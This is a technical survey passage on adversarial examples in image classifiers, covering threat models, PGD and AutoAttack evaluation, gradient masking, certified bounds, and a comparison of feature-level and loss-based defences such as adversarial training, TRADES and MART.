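# Feature-level and loss-based defences against adversarial examples in deep networks

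## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, even though the correct answer is still the same. The best-known cases are images. A deep network, which is a model that passes its input through many layers of simple numerical operations, may label a photograph correctly but give a confident wrong label after an attacker shifts the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. Researchers reported this effect in deep networks in 2013. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that one quick calculation produces such images for many kinds of model. The problem also extends beyond images. Malware writers, for example, have a reason to look for small edits that get their programs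 past a detector.

A network is robust to the extent that its answers stay correct under such changes. Two families of defence aim to improve robustness. Loss-based defences change the objective that the network minimises during training, most often by training on attacked inputs (adversarial training). Feature-level defences pick out something inside the network, such as a neuron or a concept, and change how the network computes or uses it. How the two compare depends heavily on how robustness is measured, because a defence can score well by defeating only the attack used in the test.

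### What the attacker may do

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and may change. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat it as part of the defence, because without one nobody can say what would count as breaking the defence. The attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular wrong label (a targeted attack). A white-box attacker knows the network and all its parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows everything except small, replaceable secrets, such as fresh random numbers. Cryptographers make the same assumption because a system should stay secure even after its design leaks.

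An attacker is usually limited by how far the altered image may be from the original. Let an image *x* be a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and let *δ* be the list of changes to those numbers. The ℓ∞ ball of radius *ε* contains every *δ* whose entries are all at most *ε* in absolute value. The ℓ2 ball contains every *δ* whose Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is at most *ε*. An ℓ∞ attacker can therefore change every pixel, but only slightly, while an ℓ2 attacker has a limit on the total change and can concentrate much of it in a few pixels.

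CIFAR-10, the most common test set in this field, comes from 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. ImageNet is far larger, and its usual version has 1,000 classes and more than a million training photographs. The usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets the attacker move each colour value by up to eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale of ordinary image files. The usual budget on ImageNet is 4/255. ℓ2 tests on CIFAR-10 commonly allow a perturbation of length up to 0.5.

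Carlini and colleagues concede that these norm balls are a poor match for real attackers, who may rotate an image or rewrite a malicious program in any way that keeps it harmful. They still use norm balls because the definition is exact, and because a network that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones. The perturbation budget also has to be small enough that the correct label stays the same. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any image into a plain grey square.

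Once the threat model is fixed, a defence has to be judged on both clean accuracy and robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. Papers on defences often don't compare clean accuracy with that of undefended networks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 186 networks from a public leaderboard. The most robust CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%, while the best ordinary network reaches 99.5% on clean images. Some of that gap in clean accuracy comes from differences in architecture. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a related design, the robust CIFAR-10 networks had clean accuracy 7.6 percentage points lower on average.

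### Why tiny changes add up

A linear classifier shows how such small changes can do so much harm. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses between two classes by whether the sum is above or below zero. Suppose it classifies CIFAR-10 images, so it has 3,072 weights, and the average absolute value of those weights is 0.01. The attacker wants to lower the sum and may change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. The best attack lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one, each by the full amount.

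One pixel value then contributes about 0.01 × 0.031, or 0.0003, to the change in score. That is negligible. But all 3,072 contributions point the same way, and together they come to

$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 0.96$$

An image with a score of 0.9 therefore changes class. In general, an attacker can change the score by up to *ε* times the average absolute weight times the number of inputs, so the score can change more for a larger image even though no pixel changes more.

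Random noise of the same size changes the score very little, because its contributions mostly cancel. If every weight has size 0.01 and each value moves up or down by 8/255 with equal probability, the score typically shifts by about 0.017, some 55 times less than the attacker achieves. This is why a network can classify noisy photographs well and still be easy to attack. With the same weights, an ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 0.5 can shift the score by about 0.28.

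Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With a much larger budget of 0.25 per pixel, the attack raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They argued that deep networks are also vulnerable because they are close to linear near an image. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that real networks are noticeably less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions, and that an image and its attacked version do not lie in the same linear region. Many small contributions do add up, but that doesn't fully explain what happens in a deep network.

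### Projected gradient descent

To attack a deep network, the attacker can use the gradient of the loss in place of the linear classifier's weights. The loss is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and the gradient gives the rate at which it changes as each pixel value changes. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. This is the best attack on the linear classifier, but a deep network's gradient changes along the way, so a single large step can miss the best attack.

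Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead. For an ℓ∞ ball, one step is

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

Here *x_t* is the current version of the image, *y* is the correct label and *L* is the loss. The symbol ∇ₓ stands for the gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only its direction for each pixel value, +1 or −1, and the step size *α* sets how far to move. Proj, the projection, then puts back inside the allowed ball *B* anything that has left it. Take a pixel value of 100 on the 0-to-255 scale, a budget of 8 and steps of 2. Four steps in the same direction bring it to 108, a fifth would bring it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108. For an ℓ2 ball the attacker scales the whole gradient to a fixed length instead of taking signs, and the projection shortens *δ* when it is too long.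 (The word "descent" is a little confusing for a method that climbs. It descends on the negative of the loss.)

Mądry and colleagues started PGD from a random point in the ball, and for some images they repeated this from 100,000 starting points. The attacks ended at different points but with very similar losses. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would find a much higher loss than PGD does, and PGD became the standard test.

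Testing the same network against different attacks shows how much the choice of attack affects measured robustness. The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy, at a budget of 8/255, of two adversarially trained networks, one from Mądry and colleagues and the other a baseline from *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

| Attack | Mądry and colleagues | Gonçalves and colleagues |
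|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.3% | 85.04% |
| FGSM | 56.1% | 56.96% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% | – |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% | 49.12% |
| PGD, 100 steps | – | 47.51% |
| AutoAttack | – | 44.28% |

The second network's accuracy is almost 13 points lower under the strongest attack than under the weakest. A reported five-point gain under 20-step PGD may therefore reflect a better defence, or only one on which 20-step PGD works less well.

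### AutoAttack

The last row of the table comes from a set of attacks that Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, put together because PGD was letting weak defences through. They blamed two things in particular, the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. AutoAttack runs four attacks:

- a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, going back each time to the best point so far
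- the same procedure with a different loss, built from ratios of differences between the network's class scores
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, not the highest loss within a fixed ball
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and searches by random changes, keeping those that help.

An image counts as a failure if any one of the four attacks succeeds on it. The settings are the same for every defence, so a defender can't choose weak ones by accident. Croce and Hein ran the set on 49 networks without random components, and in all but one case it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. They offered it as a minimum test and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

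### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Three of the four attacks in AutoAttack follow gradients, but a network can have useless gradients and still be as easy to fool as ever, a problem called gradient masking. The simplest way to cause it is to multiply the network's class scores by a large constant. A network turns these scores into probabilities with an exponential formula, so if the correct class leads a rival by 5 points, the rival gets a probability of a bit under 1%. Multiplying all the scores by 100 raises the lead to 500. The network still picks the same class for every image, so it has exactly the same adversarial examples, but the rival's probability is now so small that a computer working at ordinary precision rounds it to zero. The cross-entropy gradient also becomes zero, so PGD can't use it to find an adversarial example.

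Croce and Hein found that the scale of a published CIFAR-10 network's output scores made it look more robust than it was. The network's accuracy was 81.30% on clean images and 79.67% under their improved PGD with the cross-entropy loss, which would make it almost immune to attack. Under all four attacks in AutoAttack, its accuracy was 40.22%. Dividing the output scores by a constant was enough to make ordinary PGD far more effective. The second loss in AutoAttack avoids the problem because rescaling the scores doesn't change the loss.

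*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three other ways to get the same result. A defence may contain an operation with no usable derivative, such as rounding. It may be random, so that the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. Or it may chain together so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes during backpropagation. The paper also lists warning signs, most of which involve a weak attack beating a strong one. One-step attacks should not do better than PGD, gradient-free attacks should not do better than gradient-based ones, and every attack should always succeed when the perturbation size is unlimited.

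Training can produce masking unintentionally. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) studies a failure of adversarial training with one-step attacks, in which accuracy under FGSM rises sharply and can even exceed clean accuracy, while accuracy under PGD collapses to nearly 0%. If tested only with FGSM, such a network would appear more robust than any defence that actually works.

The remedy is an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the defence in order to defeat it. If the defence rounds the pixel values, the attacker can keep the rounding when running the network but ignore it when computing the gradient. If the defence is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences with adaptive attacks, although the people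 who proposed them had already tested almost all of them this way. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they conclude that the design of adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

This limits what AutoAttack results can show. The public leaderboard *RobustBench* uses AutoAttack as its standard test, but its organisers also invite results from adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack's results suggest that a score is too high. This caution is especially important for feature-level defences, because standard attacks were designed for standard networks, and adding a component inside the network changes how gradients flow through it.

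### Upper and lower bounds

The true robust accuracy of a network on a test set is the share of images that it classifies correctly under *every* allowed change. There are too many changes to check them all. Even if they are restricted to whole steps on the 0-to-255 scale, a budget of 8 allows up to 17 settings for each of the 3,072 values in a small image, or up to about 10^3,780 versions of that image. A successful attack proves that the network fails on an image, but an attack tries only a tiny fraction of the possible versions, so the network may still fail on one that the attack missed. Robust accuracy measured with any finite set of attacks is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and adding another attack can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

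Certified methods prove that no allowed change can alter the network's answer on a given image. This is easy for the linear classifier above. Its score can fall by at most 0.96, so an image with a score of 1.2 is safe from every attack within the budget, including those not yet invented. For a deep network, one approach is to calculate the range of values that each layer could produce and check that the correct class always scores highest. These ranges are usually wider than they need to be, so the method fails to certify some images that are safe. The share of images it certifies is therefore a lower bound on the network's accuracy under attack.

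The proven lower bound on robust accuracy is sometimes close to the upper bound found by an attack. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Croce and Hein tested a network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at a budget of 0.3 per pixel. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 93.96%. The true robust accuracy lies between these two figures, which differ by 0.64 points, or 64 images out of 10,000.

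CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is much harder to certify. In 2020 Croce and Hein judged that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training in that setting. Carlini and colleagues also note that a proof covers only the images it has been run on, not new ones.

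## What makes a defence feature-level or loss-based

Gonçalves and colleagues divide current defences into two groups. Training strategies use attacked inputs to build new objectives or penalty terms and leave the network's architecture alone. Plug-in methods insert small modules that modify the network's internal representations. Plain adversarial training fits easily into the first group because only the loss changes, but their own method is harder to place because it trains a channel-rescaling module with two new loss terms. Their results tables also list RiFT as a plug-in method, although according to its title it is a kind of fine-tuning, which changes weights without adding a component.

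Other schemes classify defences by the strength of the evidence that they work. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, separate certified defences from empirical ones, which only seem to resist known attacks. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) makes the same split, then divides empirical defences into robust training, detection of attacked inputs and purification of inputs. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, names three classes that have held up against attack: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. None of these schemes distinguishes robustness due to the training objective from robustness due to a change in the network's internal features.

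A defence that changes the training objective is loss-based only if the deployed network still performs the same operations as an undefended one, with different weights. A feature-level defence must act on particular features rather than on the network's internals as a whole. The word "feature" makes this second definition problematic.

### Four meanings of "feature"

A feature can be a pattern in the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function *f* that turns an input into a number. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does so after the attacker has made the worst allowed change:

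$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0 \qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in B}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over the data, and *B* is again the set of allowed changes. This report calls a feature non-robust if it is useful but fragile, meaning that it meets the condition on the left but fails the one on the right.

A feature can also be a neuron, which is one number in a layer's output, or a channel, which in an image network is the grid of numbers that one filter produces across the image. It can be a direction in activation space. A layer with 500 neurons outputs a point in a 500-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons. A feature can also be a concept that a person can name, such as fur. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "concept" more broadly, for any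 distinct and reusable unit of information, whether or not people have a word for it. If a person chooses the concepts for a defence, they have to be concepts that a person can name.

Interpretability researchers have not settled on one meaning of "feature". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds the word applied to neurons, directions, entries in learned dictionaries and parts of circuits, and attributes this to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and were not confident in any. They used the word for a property of the input that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

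A small example shows why the choice matters to a defender. Suppose a network has to tell cats (+1) from lorries (−1), and two patterns in the images predict the label. One is fur. The other is a faint arrangement of pixels that nobody has a name for. Let *f* and *p* be the strengths with which a two-neuron layer registers them, both +1 for a typical cat and −1 for a typical lorry. An attacker can move *f* by at most 0.3 but can move *p* by up to 2. Each neuron mixes the two patterns:

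$$n_1 = 0.8f - 0.6p \qquad n_2 = 0.6f + 0.8p$$

For a cat, the first neuron's value is 0.2 and the second's is 1.4. The attacker can reduce the first to −1.0 by raising *p* by 2, or the second to −0.2 by lowering *p* by 2. Either way, a neuron that was positive for cats turns negative.

The claim "this layer has one robust feature and one fragile feature" is true if "feature" means a pattern in the data. It is also true if "feature" means a direction, because 0.8*n*₁ + 0.6*n*₂ equals *f* and −0.6*n*₁ + 0.8*n*₂ equals *p*. It is false if "feature" means a neuron, since both neurons are fragile, or a named concept, since there is only one and it is robust. A defender who deletes fragile neurons will delete both neurons in the layer. One who removes the direction for *p* will keep fur intact, and one who works from a list of named concepts will never find *p*.

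The neurons in this example can change from fragile to robust while the network's answers and adversarial examples stay the same. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can transform a layer's activations and undo the transformation in the weights that follow. Here, that could give *f* a neuron to itself. The transformation can be undone this way only if no activation function (a nonlinear step applied to each neuron separately) comes in between. Convolutional image networks do have one, which encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) also says that single neurons may make no sense to a person while other directions in the same space do.

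The meanings of "feature" are easy to confuse. Ilyas and colleagues define features as functions of the input, but for a deep network they take the features to be the activations of its second-to-last layer. This is consistent, since an activation is a function of the input, but as the example shows, the neurons of a layer can all be fragile when one of the patterns behind them is not. They also concede that their definition doesn't quite match intuition, because adding a useless fragile feature to a useful robust one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust.

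Defining features as patterns in the data is too broad to mark out a family of defences. Adversarial training would then count as feature-level, because Ilyas and colleagues describe it as preventing the classifier from learning useful but non-robust combinations of features. Any defence that works probably changes which patterns a network relies on. A defence is therefore feature-level only if it singles out some of the features inside the network.

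### Three tests

The deployment test checks whether the finished network performs different operations from the undefended architecture. Different weights don't count, since all training changes weights. One can check this by seeing whether the defended weights load into the original code and give the same answers as in the defended network.

A defence passes the identification test if it has to find particular features and treat them differently from the rest. A module that suppresses some channels and leaves others unchanged passes, but a penalty applied equally to a whole layer does not, even though it uses the layer's activations.

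The removal test applies only to defences that add a part to the network. The tester removes that part after training, runs a new attack on the remaining network, and measures how much of the gain in robust accuracy is left. If most of the gain is left, the part mainly helped training find better weights. If the gain disappears, the part may have provided the robustness itself, or the later layers may have adapted to its output and now receive activations on the wrong scale. A fall in clean accuracy at the same time would point to the second explanation.

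### Applying the tests

One common kind of penalty pulls clean and attacked activations together. If *h* is the output of some internal layer, the training objective becomes

$$L(x+\delta,\,y) + \lambda\,\lVert h(x+\delta) - h(x)\rVert^2$$

where *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. The formula is full of internal activations, which makes the method look feature-level. But the penalty vanishes once training ends, and it treats all the neurons in the layer alike. It fails both the deployment test and the identification test, so it is loss-based. If the defender applied it only to channels already identified as fragile, it would pass the identification test and become a mixture.

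The same applies to a penalty that measures neurons one at a time. In *Adversarial Robustness via Stochastic Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity*, Fidel, Bitton and colleagues (2020) continue training an already trained network with an extra loss term. They apply five random changes of a fixed length to each training image and penalise how far each neuron's activation moves. They include every neuron in the penalty and leave the architecture unchanged. One of their aims is to bring the gradients of the loss close to zero around the training images. This risks gradient masking, and they also ran an attack that searches along the boundary between classes without using the loss gradient.

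An input-gradient penalty is loss-based by every test, and it doesn't need attacked images. It adds a term to the training objective for the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the pixels, so training favours networks whose loss changes slowly as the image changes. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) traces the idea to a 1992 method called double backpropagation. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) argues that a network trained with the penalty can still rely on non-robust features specific to one class.

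Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, found that this method's success depends heavily on smooth activation functions. A network built from ReLU, an activation function that passes positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, computes a function made of flat pieces joined at sharp angles. A small gradient at the training image guarantees little about the next piece, which may be why the penalty had a poor reputation. On ImageNet, with modern networks that use smooth functions, the penalty reached 52% robust accuracy, against 56% for adversarial training with three-step PGD, using 60% of the compute. Replacing ReLU with a smooth function passes the deployment test but fails the identification test, since it changes every neuron in the same way. Changing the architecture is therefore not enough to make a defence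 feature-level. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also improved robustness by training gradients to concentrate on the edges in an image. This variant is still loss-based, because the pattern it favours is in the image.

Training with finer labels is harder to classify as feature-level or loss-based. To separate animals from vehicles, for example, a defender could train the network on the labels "cat", "dog", "lorry" and "ship", then merge its outputs into two classes. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Feature Averaging* that finer labels lead to a more robust network for an idealised kind of data. The hidden layers perform the same operations as before, and the only change at deployment is the merging. The defender has to identify features as groups in the data, but does not have to find the neurons that end up representing them. By the definitions above, the method is therefore a loss-based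 defence, although it depends on more knowledge about features than most of the others do.

The module that Gonçalves and colleagues propose is a feature-level defence with a substantial loss-based part. It passes the deployment test because it stays in the network, and the identification test because a learned mask sorts the channels into two groups that are rescaled by different amounts. But one of its two loss terms pulls the class scores of clean and attacked images together, much as the activation penalty does, and the network kept about four-fifths of its gain under AutoAttack after the researchers switched the module off.

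Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2021) describe the opposite kind of mixture in *Removing Adversarial Noise in Class Activation Feature Space*. They leave a trained classifier unchanged and put a second network in front of it to clean up the image. To train this denoiser, they take the channels of the classifier's last convolutional layer, multiply each by its weight for the predicted class, and search for the image change that most disrupts the result. The denoiser then learns to undo that disruption. The training signal comes from inside the classifier, but the defence acts on the image. Removing the denoiser leaves the original, undefended classifier, so the removal test has a known answer here.

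Randomised smoothing fits neither family. It turns any classifier *f* into a new one, *g*, which adds random noise to many copies of the image and returns the class that *f* chooses most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The noise is Gaussian, and *σ* is its typical size per pixel value. If *f* picks the leading class with probability at least *p*_A and any other class with probability at most *p*_B, then Cohen and colleagues prove that no change shorter than

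$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

in ℓ2 length can alter the answer of *g*. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With *σ* = 0.5, *p*_A = 0.9 and *p*_B = 0.1, the safe radius is about 0.64. On ImageNet they certified 49% of images against changes of length up to 0.5. The vote changes what happens at deployment, so the method is not purely loss-based, and it singles out no feature. The proof assumes nothing at all about the inside of *f*. Training on noisy images usually helps *f* to reach a high *p*_A, but the guarantee comes from the vote.

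### Where a defence acts and what it learns from

These cases are hard to classify because the usual division combines two separate properties: where a defence acts when the network is in use, and what signal it learns from during training.

| Defence | What it changes at deployment | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Weights only | Correct labels of attacked images |
| Activation-matching penalty | Weights only | Internal activations, with the labels |
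| Input-gradient penalty | Weights only | Gradient of the loss at the pixels |
| Finer labels | Weights, and a merging of classes | Labels for groups within each class |
| Module of Gonçalves and colleagues | Weights, and the scale of channels | Labels and class scores, clean and attacked |
| Denoiser of Zhou and colleagues | The image, before classification | Internal activations of the classifier |
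| Randomised smoothing | Noise on the image, and a vote | Often, labels of noisy images |

A fair experiment would change one column and hold the other fixed, for example by training the same architecture with and without a module on the same loss. This isn't possible with the ranking loss that Gonçalves and colleagues use, which compares the network's error when the module turns channels down with its error when the module turns them up. An unmodified network has no module to produce these two errors, so it can't be trained on that loss. The closest available check is to switch the module off after training.

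## Defences that change the training objective

Ordinary training searches for the weights with the lowest average loss on unaltered images. Adversarial training searches for the weights with the lowest average loss on the worst version of each image that the threat model allows. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in B} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

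*θ* is the network's weights, and *B* is again the set of allowed changes. The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with an allowed change, and training chooses the weights to minimize that loss. If the worst-case cross-entropy on an image is below log 2 (about 0.69), the network gives the correct class more than half the probability under every allowed change, so no attack within the budget can succeed on that image. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training has to approximate it.

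### One step of adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues use PGD for the approximation. On CIFAR-10, the trainer takes a batch of, say, 128 images and moves each one to a random point in its ball. It then runs seven PGD steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, both on the 0-to-255 scale, while holding the weights fixed. Next, it holds the attacked images fixed, computes their loss against the correct labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower that loss. The weights will have changed by the time the same images are used again, so the trainer repeats the attack from a new random point.

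It isn't obvious that this update is legitimate. The worst change depends on the weights, yet the update treats it as a constant. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this when *δ** is an exact maximiser and the loss is smooth:

$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\delta \in B} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)$$

Intuitively, *δ** is already the attacker's best choice, so shifting it slightly barely changes the loss, and only the direct effect of the weights on the loss remains. Neither condition holds in practice, because ReLU networks are not smooth and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments, in which the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

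Training with seven attack steps per weight update takes eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training. A single-step attack would take far less computation, but it can lead to the collapse in PGD accuracy described earlier. Teymourian and colleagues attribute this to the fixed step size. After the collapse, their network did well against FGSM changes of 6/255 but badly against changes of 2/255. It had become accurate on changes about as large as those used in training, but not on smaller ones. Their remedy, SORA, draws a random step size for each pixel value and lowers the maximum step size when the gradient changes direction between the start and end of the step.

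Adversarial training also needs a larger network, because the boundary between classes has to go around a whole ball of inputs around each image, not just the image itself. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, very small networks trained with PGD predicted the same class for every image, although ordinary training could make the same networks accurate.

### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from the fact that a network can fail under attack in two ways. It may get the image wrong even without an attack (natural error), or it may get the image right but lie close enough to a class boundary for an allowed change to push it across (boundary error). Every failure is one or the other and none is both, so

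$$R_{\text{robust}} = R_{\text{natural}} + R_{\text{boundary}}$$

The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has a natural error of 12.7% and a boundary error of 41.5% under 20-step PGD, so most of its errors under attack are on images that it classifies correctly when they are unperturbed.

Training can't minimise these error rates directly, because an error count stays flat as the weights change and then jumps. Zhang and colleagues replace each one with a smooth upper bound. Cross-entropy on the clean image stands in for natural error. For boundary error they use a measure of how far an attacker can move the network's output away from its own output on the clean image. The resulting method is TRADES, and its loss for many classes is usually written as

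$$L\big(f(x),\,y\big) + \beta \max_{\delta \in B} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

where *f*(*x*) is the list of class probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares two such lists *p* and *q* by adding up *p*ₖ log(*p*ₖ/*q*ₖ) over the classes. It is zero when they are identical.

The second term doesn't contain the correct label, so unlabelled images can contribute to it. It can be zero on a misclassified image if the network gives the same wrong output everywhere in the ball, which is fine because the first term already penalises that mistake. At the clean image, the two outputs are the same and the gradient of the divergence is zero, so PGD has to start from a tiny random displacement.

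Zhang and colleagues prove that, for two classes, their bound holds for any data distribution and no bound of this kind could be tighter across all distributions. They describe the multi-class version as a heuristic. It may work less well when there are many classes, because, as *THAT* (2021) points out, the divergence sums contributions from every class, and classes to which the network already assigns very low probability can dominate the total.

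The number *β* sets the price of boundary error relative to natural error. Zhang and colleagues varied it on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, and attacked the results with 20-step PGD:

| *β* | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising *β* from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 4 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds only 6 more points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by about another 5.

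Zhang and colleagues illustrate the extremes of the trade-off with points on a line whose correct labels alternate in stripes exactly as wide as the attacker's budget. A classifier that labels every unperturbed point correctly fails on every point under attack, while one that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. TRADES approaches the first classifier as *β* shrinks to zero and the second as *β* grows without limit. However, the attacker in this example can move a point into a stripe with a different correct label, which an adversarial example is not supposed to do, so the example doesn't show that the trade-off is unavoidable for images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) suggests that part of the trade-off comes from having too little data. It proves that robust self-training, which adds unlabelled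 examples to adversarial training, eliminates the trade-off in linear regression without noise.

TRADES with *β* = 6 reached 56.61% accuracy under 20-step PGD, against 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network, which had the same architecture. Later comparisons under AutoAttack found a smaller advantage. *MemLoss* (Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2025) reports 48.84% for TRADES and 45.83% for plain adversarial training with ResNet-18. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) reports 47.62% and 46.74%. TRADES had lower clean accuracy in both comparisons, by 1.3 and 3.3 points respectively.

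The advantage of TRADES looks larger when training starts from a network that already performs well on another task. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks with plain adversarial training and with TRADES, using three fine-tuning schemes and six small datasets, for a total of 1,440 combinations. Training used ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255. The tests covered clean images, ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, and ordinary corruptions such as blur and snow. TRADES did better overall, and its lead grew with the size of the network. The lead was clearest in convolutional networks and in hybrids that combine convolution with attention (the mechanism behind transformers). The two losses performed about equally well in purely attention-based networks. One small hybrid, EdgeNeXt, averaged about 49% across all datasets and tests with TRADES and 43% with plain adversarial training.

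For the networks in that benchmark that were already robust before fine-tuning, switching to a different loss gave the best result on five of the six datasets. But these networks had all been through plain adversarial training, so switching always meant using TRADES. It is therefore unclear whether changing the loss helped or TRADES was the better choice regardless.

### Giving more weight to difficult images

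TRADES applies the same *β* to every image. MART, which Wang, Zou and colleagues introduced in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (2020), concentrates on the images that the network gets wrong. It begins with the loss of adversarial training and adds the divergence from TRADES, multiplied by one minus the probability of the correct class on the clean image. Leaving out a small modification to the first term, the loss is

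$$L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)\,\big(1 - f_y(x)\big)$$

An image whose correct class gets a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.1 in the second term. If the correct class gets 0.2, the weight is 0.8, so the same instability adds eight times as much to the loss.

MART does well against PGD but loses its advantage against stronger attacks. In Wang and Liu's comparison, it scored 53.00% under 20-step PGD, over two points more than plain adversarial training, but its 46.70% under AutoAttack was about the same as plain adversarial training's score. Its clean accuracy was five points lower than that of plain adversarial training. Mahdi and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared MART with TRADES. MART was a point ahead under 40-step PGD with five restarts, but 1.6 points behind under AutoAttack.

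Wang and Liu also question the idea that training should push harder on difficult images. In an adversarially trained network, they found that the class scores moved less on images where the attack succeeded than on images where it failed. The attack seems to succeed on these images because they are too close to the class boundary, and forcing their scores to move even less may not fix that. Wang and Liu's method, RPAT, instead adds a penalty that pushes the scores to change evenly, so that they have moved halfway when the image is halfway to its attacked version. This raised the accuracy of plain adversarial training under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 48.00%, but it improved MART by only 0.3 points and made TRADES slightly worse.

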